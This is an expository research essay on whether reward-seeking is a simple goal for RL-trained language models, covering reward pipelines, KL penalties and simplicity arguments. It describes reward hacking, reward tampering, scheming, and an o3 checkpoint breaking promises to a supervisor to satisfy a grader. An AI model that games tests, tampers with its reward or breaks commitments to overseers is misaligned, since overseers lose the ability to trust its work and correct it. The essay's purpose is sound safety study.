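# Is "Maximize Reward" a Simple Goal When the Reward Has Many Parts?

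## Why it matters whether reward is a simple idea

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents) apply it after a first stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The score is usually called reward, and some AI safety researchers worry that a capable model could come to care about the reward itself. Such a model, called a reward-seeker, values doing well by some part of the reward process for its own sake, and does its work only because doing so earns a good score.

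Part of the case for expecting reward-seekers is that their goal seems simple. "Get reward" is two words long and applies to every task in training, and there is some reason to think that training leans towards simple solutions. But in current training, a single run may draw its scores from software tests, other models and people, in a mix that varies by task. It is therefore not obvious what a model pursuing "reward" would be pursuing, or how simple that goal would be.

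### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model under training the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. If asked for a short program, the policy could write any of thousands, some far more likely than others. In training, it writes one, and a grader scores it. The grader might be a test suite, a person, or another model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives two simple examples of rewards. For tasks with a known answer, a fixed rule extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the correct one, and the reward is 1.0 for an exact match and 0.0 otherwise. When the correct answer hasn't been supplied, the training program asks an evaluator model a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "YES". A probability of 0.9 gives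 a reward of about −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives about −0.69, so a more confident "YES" earns a higher reward.

Then comes the update. In the simplest textbook version it looks like this:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), x is the task, y is the model's output and π is the probability the model gave to that output. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that would most increase that probability. R is the reward, b is a baseline, often the average reward on similar attempts, and η sets the size of the step. If half of all attempts succeed, and success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, then b is 0.5. A correct answer then moves the parameters towards producing that answer again, and a wrong answer pushes them equally hard away from repeating it. An episode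 is the stretch of behaviour that one update rewards or penalizes as a whole.

R enters this formula only as a multiplier, after the model has finished its answer. The arithmetic doesn't require the model to see R, predict it, or have any concept of it.

### Why reward need not become the goal

That observation underlies the best-known objection to the worry. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations will mostly be about the task. In his example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The parts of the robot's network that are active at the time deal with spotting, reaching for and grasping trash, so those parts grow stronger. If the robot later works out that the button causes the strengthening, it still has no history of reinforcement for thoughts about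 buttons, and Turner sees no reason why it should now want to press one. If anything, it has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would reshape the robot into one that no longer cares about trash.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that aim at high reward. If selection always produced such aims, humans would try to maximize their genetic fitness, which evolution selected for, and they do not. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the target in a training maze is always the only red object, training favours "go to the red thing" exactly as much as "get reward".

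Turner's claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. It covers only a strict kind of reward-seeker, one that would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, and only a particular family of algorithms, of which the formula above is the simplest member. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, includes an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also left two questions open in 2022. One was whether a very broad set of training tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because that thinking helps with both mazes and sonnets, while each task-specific skill helps with only one kind of task. The other was what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which he had not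 yet analysed.

Both conditions hold for current language models. They train on a wide mix of tasks, and their pretraining text includes a great deal about rewards, graders and tests. A thought such as "the tests probably check the empty list" can therefore occur at the start of reinforcement learning, and if it leads to a better score, the update will strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not turn a model into a reward-seeker of the strict kind.

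Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He agrees that the structure of training does not settle what goals a model ends up with, so the prediction that training will produce a reward-seeker could be false. But he finds it natural to give special weight to goals close to reward, because they produce high-scoring behaviour, especially in a model that understands it is in training. A goal such as curiosity will sometimes lead to behaviour that scores lower, and trainers can build situations where this happens and penalize the result.

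There is now also some direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend much more on what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they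 described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets beliefs about the grader guide its actions. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. Still, the evidence makes it hard to treat reward-seeking as only a theoretical possibility.

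### The argument from simplicity

Saying that a model "has a goal" is shorthand for a fairly modest claim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) defines a seeker of X as a pattern in the model's computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. The definition is meant for predicting behaviour and does not require the network to contain a distinct "goal" part. The simplicity argument uses "goal" in this sense.

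1. One short goal, "get reward", would produce well-scored behaviour on all the training tasks.
2. Where several solutions would score equally well, training tends to settle on a short one.
3. So training may settle on the goal of getting reward.

Comparing this goal with its rivals supports the opening premise. A model that fixes bugs, writes summaries and solves chemistry problems could have a separate drive for each kind of work, or a single goal together with knowledge of what earns a good score in each case. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that separate drives don't help when the model meets a kind of task it has no drive for yet, whereas a model that aims at a good score can start from whatever it knows about how the new task will be scored. Each new environment therefore strengthens the general goal. *Physics of RL* (2026), a small mathematical model by Alex Meinke of Apollo Research,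 makes the same intuition more exact. Under its assumptions, reward-seeking becomes dominant once the training environments are varied enough, provided that it has some initial advantage and carries over between environments better than task-specific skills do. Meinke calls several of his assumptions unrealistic, and he notes that reward-seeking need not develop even in an endless training run, since a model could in principle memorize a good action for every situation it meets.

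The premise about short solutions is shakier. There is more than one way to measure the length of a solution inside a neural network, and the measures may disagree. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the reason for the premise that Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that raises reward. He also mentions evidence that neural networks tend towards simple functions even before they are trained for reward, but adds that he has not looked into it in depth.

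Even if both premises hold, they support only a "may" in the conclusion, because simplicity does not favour reward alone. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several neighbouring goals that are just as general, including having each single action reinforced regardless of the rest of the episode, and being deployed regardless of the reward. People have also used simplicity to argue for a different outcome, scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later.

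The length of an English phrase is also poor evidence of how simple the goal is. "Obey the tax code" is four words long, but the tax code fills volumes. A person can still adopt it as a goal easily if those volumes are already available and it is clear which ones they are. With "get reward", it is unclear what the phrase refers to.

### Three things the word could name

In a dispute with Richard Ngo over whether reward is too abstract for a model to learn as a goal, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a chain of causes: the model does the task, people think it did the task, the model gets high reward, and the training algorithm selects it by strengthening whatever produced the behaviour. He argued that the later steps sometimes diverge from the earlier ones. People judge imperfectly whether a job was done, so training will contain cases where doing the job differs from appearing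 to have done it. In those cases, a model that cares only about the job will score worse than a model that cares about the judgement.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that merges calendar appointments that overlap or touch. As in Mallen and Shlegeris's simplified coding agent, the reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a network that uses earlier human or AI preferences to predict how good an output would seem to a judge. In this example, the function passes nine of ten tests and the reward model returns 0.6.

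The word "reward" could now pick out at least three things, or referents:

- **The rater's approval** is a person's favourable opinion of the code, the thing that a rating is supposed to record. It belongs at Christiano's link "people think that it did the task". Quite possibly nobody reads this particular function, and then approval is present only at second hand, through the old ratings that went into the reward model.
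- **The grader's verdict** is the judgement a grader returns before anything combines it with other terms. There are two verdicts here, nine out of ten from the tests and 0.6 from the reward model. They come just before the high reward in Christiano's chain, and a test suite can deliver its verdict without any person forming a view.
- **The stored number** is 9.6, the final score that the training system holds in memory and uses to compute the update. It is the last stop before selection.

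Usually a good function does what the user asked, scores well with the grader and wins approval, so it makes no practical difference which of these a model pursues. The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the failed test is mistaken, and requires a 9-to-10 appointment and a 10-to-11 appointment to stay separate. A model that pursues the user's request accepts a score of nine. A model that pursues the grader's verdict, if it can guess what the test checks, writes code with the wrong behaviour and scores ten. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, without altering the scoring system. A model that pursues approval would focus on how the code looks to a reader, and might leave in a fault that no reader is likely to notice.

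A model that pursues the stored number would also try to pass the mistaken test, as long as passing tests is the only way to raise the number. If it gained write access to the right machine, it could skip the tests and replace 9.6 with a larger number, which is reward tampering. However, Mallen and Shlegeris observe that a model that edits only the copy of the reward in the log files gains no selection advantage, because the update doesn't use that copy.

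Most writing on reward-seekers does not separate these cases. Carlsmith groups them as "reward on the episode", which is reasonable because they rise and fall together in training, but he warns that models seeking different components might behave very differently elsewhere. Meinke told readers of his model that he was not trying to distinguish a model that thinks about what the grader wants from one that thinks about a number in a memory location. Højmark and colleagues use a definition that covers the grader, the reward signal and the oversight process, but the beliefs they altered were about a grader's preferences. Their o3 result is therefore much more relevant to the grader's verdict than to the stored number.

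The distinction matters for safety because the goals are probably not equally dangerous. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* rates reward-seekers and similar AIs as more likely than schemers and safer in many ways, but as sharing some of the same catastrophic risks. *Fitness-Seekers* describes a rough trend in which goals further along the causal chain tend to be more dangerous and harder to notice. Its examples, scheming and pursuing influence for its own sake, lie beyond the stored number, so it is unclear whether the trend also holds among the three referents here. It also remains open which of the three is easiest for a model to adopt as its goal, and whether that goal would give the model a reason to deceive people or seize the machinery that scores it.

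## What goes into the reward a model is trained on

In the appointments example, the reward was a plain sum of two scores. Production training has more steps between an answer and the resulting update. The training system sends each task to one or more graders, weights their scores, and subtracts penalties for bad format or excess length. It may also penalize the policy for drifting from an earlier version of the model. It then compares the result with other attempts at the same task and caps the size of the update. Several developers have published these steps, so a reader can trace one answer through them and look for the number that should be called the "reward".

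### Which grader scores which task

Four open technical reports give a good picture of current practice. They are *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI; *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai; and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In all four, the reward comes partly from verifiers, which check an answer by rule, and partly from graders that are neural networks.

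| Model | What rules or tests score | What another model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Maths, code, instruction following | General chat, from 0 to 1 |
| GLM-4.5 | Software tasks, web search answers, single function calls | Open-ended requests, through a reward model and rubrics |
| GLM-5 | Software and terminal tasks, and whatever a rule can express in general requests | Some reasoning tasks (pass or fail), and general requests |
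| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks with easily checked answers | All other tasks, by rubric |

Olmo 3 describes a reasoning model trained on about 105,000 tasks. By a rough count, rules or tests scored about four-fifths of them. For maths, a program compares the answer with a known one and gives 1 or 0, as described earlier. For instruction following, each task has up to five constraints, which small functions check, and the answer gets 1 only if it meets them all. For code, the team tried rewarding the percentage of tests passed and also tried giving a reward only when every test passed. A function that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9 under the first scheme and 0 under the second.

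On chat tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare it to. No person scores answers at this stage, so a human rater's approval, one of the three things "reward" might mean, influences the score only through Qwen's own training.

Z.ai relied more on human judgment in the reward for GLM-4.5. Annotators compared pairs of answers for qualities such as safety and factual correctness, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. A language model also scored answers against rubrics, which differed depending on whether the question had an objectively correct answer. For instruction following, Z.ai combined fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques.

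The GLM-5 developers mix graders because each kind has weaknesses. Rules are precise, but cover only what a rule can express. A reward model that outputs only a number gives steady scores, but the policy can learn to exploit superficial patterns that the reward model scores highly. A generative reward model, which is a language model that evaluates the answer in words before scoring it, resists this better, but its scores for the same answer vary more. There is also some evidence that mixing improves performance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, includes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either kind alone.

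For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers against a rubric instead of relying on a conventional, separate reward model. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the network's judging as well as its answering, so its verdict on the same essay could change over the course of training.

### From several verdicts to one score

A rubric score is usually a blend before it meets any other score. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, prompt a language model to write a rubric from a question and a reference answer. Each item gets a weight and one of four labels: essential, important, optional, or pitfall (a common mistake). In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a judge model checks each criterion, and the rubric score is the weighted share of criteria met:

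$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here, s is the judge's score on one criterion and w is that criterion's weight. If an essential criterion has weight 3 and two optional ones have weight 1 each, an answer that meets only the essential one scores 3/5, or 0.6.

That score then becomes one ingredient of a composite reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* is unusually open about its recipe:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

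The last three terms reward the expected layout, good citations and enough use of the search tool. A report that met none of the rubric's criteria but was perfect on everything else would score 0.5, the same as a report that met every criterion and failed on everything else, although a reader could easily tell them apart.

Some pipelines require correct format before they score anything else, instead of counting format as one part of the reward. When an agent in GLM-4.5's training calls a tool in the wrong format, the system halts the attempt and gives it zero. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which trains models to avoid unsupported claims in long answers, imposes a fixed penalty if the answer is too short or omits the marker that closes the model's reasoning. It added the length check after answers in some early runs shrank sharply within a few training steps, since a model that says less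 makes fewer unsupported claims. When an answer fails either check, the system never calls the judge, so the update uses the penalty without any assessment of the answer's content.

A reward can also penalize a long answer without disqualifying it. DeepSeek applies a different length penalty to each of DeepSeek-V4's three reasoning-effort modes, so the same long answer can earn different scores depending on the mode. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that manages how much another model thinks. Only penalizing the controller for exceeding its thinking budget would give it a reason to quit early on unsolved problems, so the paper uses different penalties for correct and wrong answers. A correct answer's reward falls from 1 towards 1 − α as the controller goes further over budget, where α sets the size of the penalty.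 A wrong answer's reward falls from 0 towards −α if the controller exceeds the budget or leaves much of it unused.

In an invented coding episode, the developers weight the tests at 0.6, the reward model at 0.3 and a rubric at 0.1. The policy writes a function that passes every test, so the tests give it 1.0. The reward model gives it 0.4, perhaps because the code is clumsy, and the rubric gives it 0.6. The answer is long, so a length penalty subtracts 0.05.

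$$0.6(1.0) + 0.3(0.4) + 0.1(0.6) - 0.05 = 0.73$$

The developers chose the weights, and the function does not affect them. If the developers had swapped the weights of the tests and the reward model, the same function would have scored 0.55.

Weights can also change during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to split a job among several sub-agents. The reward combined the outcome of the job with a bonus for real speed gains and another for sub-agents that finished their work. Moonshot gradually reduced both bonuses to zero, so only the outcome counted by the end of the run.

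### From a score to an update

Some pipelines next apply a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a single answer y, the charge is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π is the policy's probability for the answer, π₀ is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose for now that the policy has barely moved, so the charge is negligible and the score stays at 0.73.

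The training system then compares the answer with its siblings, meaning other answers by the same policy to the same task. All four of the pipelines above build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lays out the original version. The system samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the advantage, and it takes the place of R − b in the update formula from the previous section. If the siblings average 0.70 with a spread of 0.10, the episode's advantage is

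$$\frac{0.73 - 0.70}{0.10} = +0.3$$

and the update makes the answer somewhat more likely. If the siblings had averaged 0.85 with the same spread, the advantage would have been −1.2, and training would have pushed the policy away from a function that passes every test.

Developers disagree about dividing by the spread. The Olmo 3 team doesn't do it because it inflates the advantages on tasks that are very easy or very hard. If only one of 32 pass-or-fail attempts succeeds, dividing by the spread gives that success an advantage of about 5.5, compared with 1 for a success in a group where half the attempts pass. Without the division, the advantages are 0.97 and 0.5. The Olmo method gives the invented episode an advantage of 0.03 instead of 0.3. The GLM-5 developers divide by the spread when training on reasoning problems, but the objective they give for agent tasks subtracts only the average,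 so one model can be trained both ways.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also compares sibling answers earlier, while computing the reward. To train a small model on maths problems, it standardizes the verifier's preference within each group of 16 answers, multiplies the result by 0.1, and adds it to a reward for correctness and format. The verifier's contribution to an answer's total reward therefore depends on how good the other 15 answers were.

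Some scores never lead to an update. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, such as full marks, every advantage is zero, and the Olmo 3 system drops the group from the batch. When training agents, the GLM-5 system discards attempts that failed because the software environment crashed and attempts that began under a version of the model that is now too old. If more than half the group remains, the system fills the gaps by repeating valid attempts, so an answer may be compared with duplicates.

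The last step limits how far the policy can move. For each token (a word or piece of a word), let ρ be the probability that the updated policy gives it, divided by the probability the policy gave it when it wrote the answer. Let A be the advantage. The system maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest value inside it. The GLM-5 developers set the lower limit at 0.2 and the upper at 0.28 for reasoning tasks. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 and the answer has a positive advantage. Raising the token's probability to 0.64 improves the objective, and raising it further adds nothing until the system collects fresh answers. With a negative advantage, the benefit of lowering it stops at 0.40. Separately, the system ignores any token whose probability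 differs by more than a factor of two between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them, a mismatch that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Because clipping acts token by token, it can make the incentives for different actions in one episode diverge slightly, which Redwood Research considers a possible source of goals narrower than reward on the whole episode.

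Now return to the KL charge and suppose it isn't negligible. At β = 0.05, an answer that the policy now finds 2.2 times as likely as the reference model did incurs a charge of about 0.04. The score falls to 0.69. In a group of 32, this lowers the group average by only about 0.001, so the advantage is now roughly

$$\frac{0.69 - 0.70}{0.10} = -0.1$$

The update has changed direction. The function, the graders and the siblings are all as they were, and the only new fact is that the policy has drifted towards this answer in the past. (The original GRPO keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the training objective instead of subtracting it from each score. In that version the advantage stays at +0.3, and a second force pulls the policy back towards the reference model.)

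### Which of these numbers is the reward?

In this episode, the test, reward model and rubric scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6. The composite is 0.73, or 0.69 after deductions, and the advantages are +0.3 and −0.1. Most engineers would probably call 0.73 the reward and log it as such. But the advantage affects the model's updates more directly, and it can be negative even when the reward is positive, as the −0.1 is here.

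The advantage is the last step before selection, but it is a poor candidate for the true reward. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, however good or bad the answers are, so a policy that solves every maths problem has the same average advantage as one that solves a tenth of them. During Olmo 3's training, the composite reward rose steadily in every domain that the developers tracked, while the average advantage could not have changed. A single answer can have a high advantage, but only by beating other answers from the same policy, so a policy as a whole cannot succeed at the goal of getting a high advantage.

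The composite of 0.73 is a more plausible goal, because a policy can raise it on average and it depends on the answer. But it also depends on weights and penalties that the developers choose and may change during the run, and the policy is unlikely to see them directly. "The tests pass" describes the code in front of the model without reference to those weights and penalties, and a model that has read a lot about software already has the concept of passing tests.

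The "stored number" from the previous section is harder to identify here, because the system in this episode holds several numbers in memory and uses all of them to compute the update. The most reasonable candidate is the composite, because it is the last number that belongs to a single answer. A model that wanted to tamper with its reward would still have to find out which number to change, and changing 0.73 to 100 would also distort the average and spread for the sibling answers.

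### What a KL penalty asks for

The KL charge has a further consequence, which comes out only by asking what policy training would reach if it ran to perfection. With the penalty included, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over those answers of the log ratio above. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Define

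$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)). Putting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

β log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is greatest when the policy equals π*. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

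Suppose a coding task has two possible answers. One is a hack that earns 1.0, and the reference model writes it 1% of the time. The other is an honest solution that earns 0.8, and the reference model writes it 99% of the time. Under π*, the odds of the hack are (0.01/0.99) × exp(0.2/β).

| β | Factor by which the odds of the hack rise | Probability of the hack under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
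| 0.1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | over 99% |

At β = 0.05, the best possible policy, π*, picks the higher-scoring answer about a third of the time. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty, and π* totals 0.82. A policy that was always honest would total 0.80. A policy that always hacked would get the maximum reward of 1.0, but a penalty of 0.23 would reduce its total to 0.77, the lowest of the three.

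How often the best policy hacks depends heavily on how often the reference model did. If the reference model wrote the hack once in a million attempts instead of once in a hundred, the best policy at β = 0.02 would hack about 2% of the time instead of nearly always.

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a way of updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence about which answers are good, and π* combines the two. β sets how far to trust the evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty amounts to a modest update, whereas training without one amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes two divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty measures distance from the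 reference model, π₀, while training under that penalty reduces the distance to a different distribution, π*.

The optimum of an objective with a KL penalty is a particular spread of behaviour rather than pure reward maximization, and part of the objective concerns the policy itself. The penalty can't be calculated from a finished function alone, because it depends on how likely the trained model and the reference model were to write that function. Passing tests, a pleased reader and a large number in memory are all outcomes a model could try to bring about. The KL term has no corresponding outcome, except perhaps "I have not changed much since before this training", which would be an odd goal for a model to learn while training is changing it.

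This result is about behaviour, though, and doesn't show what happens inside the network. A policy that hacks 36% of the time might contain a reward-seeking pattern that determines its behaviour in about a third of cases, or a habit of special-casing tests that doesn't involve reward. Both are consistent with the mathematics. The result does undermine the inference from "training maximizes reward" to "the ideal product of training is something that maximizes reward", at least where the penalty applies.

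The KL penalty may also fail to prevent runaway scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus some error. If large errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the penalty lets the best policy become more and more useful. If large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

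For example, suppose the reference model writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, and a faulty grader gives that answer a reward of 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts raises its average reward by about 10, while its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.006. For almost any plausible β, the gain in reward is larger than the KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that later sources of reward could be different. Many graders in current pipelines cannot produce the catastrophic case, because a score bounded between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail. But the hack in the table earned only 1.0 and still dominated once the penalty was weak enough.

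### Where the penalty survives

Most of the pipelines described above have dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. GLM-4.5's reasoning stage does not use it, and the GLM-5 developers removed it to speed up improvement. The Olmo 3 team also left it out, which they call common practice, and found that this did not destabilize training or cause over-optimization. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, kept the penalty but varied its strength by domain, down to zero where necessary. DeepSeek adapted the V3.2 pipeline, with similar settings, to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4, so their training probably also used the penalty in some domains.

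*Conditioning Predictive Models* cites earlier evidence that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has drifted a certain distance from the reference model. With the penalty, a policy could get more reward from an imperfect grader for the same amount of drift, but it did no better by the true standard.

The argument against the pure maximizer is much weaker without the penalty. As β shrinks to zero, π* puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, so the written objective becomes to get as much reward as possible. The remaining limits on the policy are practical. Training starts from a pretrained model, stops after a limited number of steps, and can strengthen only the answers that the policy actually writes. A hack that comes up 1% of the time will appear in about a quarter of groups of 32, which gives training plenty of chances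 to reinforce it, while one that comes up once in a million attempts will probably not appear at all unless the run is enormous. The starting model therefore still affects the outcome, but training does not aim for any particular balance between the model's original behavior and the reward.

In two of these pipelines, KL divergence comes back at the end, in a different job. The last stage of GLM-5's training is distillation, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of teacher models. The teachers are copies of GLM-5 from the end of earlier stages, and the purpose is to recover skills that the later stages eroded. The developers reuse the reinforcement learning formula but replace the advantage with

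$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})}{\pi(\text{token})}$$

which is positive when the teacher finds a token more likely than the current policy does. The group size drops to one because no comparison with siblings is needed. DeepSeek-V4 goes further. DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage altogether and used more than ten specialist teachers, each trained on its own domain with its own rewards. The final model minimizes a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the teachers, so that it learns from the maths specialist on maths and from the coding specialist on code.

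This stage uses no grader. The final model is trained to behave as its teachers do, so the test suites and rubrics influence it only through the teachers' probabilities. If a coding specialist had learned to game the tests on a third of some set of tasks, the final model would best meet this objective by gaming them on a third as well.

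## How the cost of a learned goal can be counted

The length of a composite reward's description may have little to do with how complicated "get reward" is as a goal for the model. A complete description would fill many pages, but those pages reflect how much the engineers had to write down.

The usual unit is the bit. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits pick out one item among 1,024. The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to specify it in a given code.

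### What "simple" can mean

One way to measure the simplicity of a trained network's algorithm is to work out what the algorithm is and write it as a Python program. The shorter the program, the simpler the algorithm. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity" and finds it in the work of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has argued that training may favour scheming. This measure is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen idealized computer.

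Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network uses to carry out the algorithm. This doesn't require a second language for describing the algorithm, and training has to divide a network's parameters among tasks. He leaves open how to do the counting, which is a serious gap because a single parameter probably contributes to many abilities.

Both measures can be misleading if they ignore what the model already knows. A model that understands tests, graders and scores already has those concepts, whether or not it cares about them. A goal then adds only what is needed to make one of those concepts guide the model's behaviour. In a simplified picture that Hubinger sometimes uses, the model has a slot for its goal, and the slot contains a pointer, which is a short instruction to pursue a concept represented elsewhere in the model.

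Carlsmith also warns against using "simple" to mean "probable". Before any evidence comes in, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and some people would call it simpler for that reason alone. In that sense, calling reward-seeking simple only restates that it is probable, so it can't be a reason to expect reward-seekers.

### Carlsmith's two estimates

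To put a limit on the cost of a concept, Carlsmith takes a model with a trillion parameters. He supposes that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then honesty costs at most about

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{6}$$

parameters. If a rival goal needed only one parameter, choosing it would save 999,999, or about a millionth of the model's capacity. Strictly, the figure is an average over concepts. Carlsmith considers it conservative, and since a large dictionary has around 500,000 words, he is probably right.

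Even this saving is mostly unavailable. A schemer has to understand honesty and reward to play along with training convincingly, so it needs parameters to represent those concepts too. The remaining difference is in the pointer, the parameters that direct the model's motivation at one concept rather than another. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to understand, but it is not obvious that a model that understands both would need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

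His pointer estimate assumes that a model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could become goals. Labels of 50 bits can give every concept a different name, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. He also assumes that the goal in question has a pointer of roughly average length and that each bit takes one parameter. The simplest possible goal would then need at most 50 fewer parameters than this one, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

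This limit applies only to the average, so a code can give an obscure concept a label longer than 50 bits if it gives common concepts shorter ones. Carlsmith imagines a database in which the goal that the designers specified is at location 12,634 and reward is at location 35,364, while some goals that would motivate scheming might be among the first hundred. In binary, those addresses take 14 bits, 16 bits and at most 7 bits. He doubts that anyone should rely on this picture, partly because it gives no reason why a concept that is simple to represent should also be simple to look up.

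*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measurement of how little training can add to a model and still improve it. The researchers froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used reinforcement learning to adjust only a few added numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers through the network. With 13 of them, 26 bytes in total, accuracy on a set of maths word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Part of that gain comes from the set-up, since in the paper's other main experiment the same model scored 88% on these problems before this training, and 13 numbers raised it only to 92%. But across the six benchmarks in that experiment, 196 numbers recovered 87% of the average improvement from training every parameter.

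This is the kind of cost Carlsmith has in mind, because it counts only what training adds to a model that already knows a great deal. Larger models needed fewer added numbers to get close to their best performance, as one would expect if training can draw on what a model already knows. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and that training changed only their style, perhaps by making answers longer. However, the experiment covers only maths, and it measures the cost of a skill rather than a goal, since the same 13 numbers would suit both a model that cares about correct answers and one that cares about its score.

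### A composite reward encoded two ways

Carlsmith's estimates treat reward as a single concept. With a composite reward, a model could hold the goal as a list of what each grader rewards, such as passing the tests on coding tasks, being clear on chat tasks, and citing sources in research reports. Or it could hold the goal as a description by role, such as "maximize whatever score this episode gets." A description by role, like "the current prime minister," stays the same length however many people have held the office, while a list of their names keeps growing.

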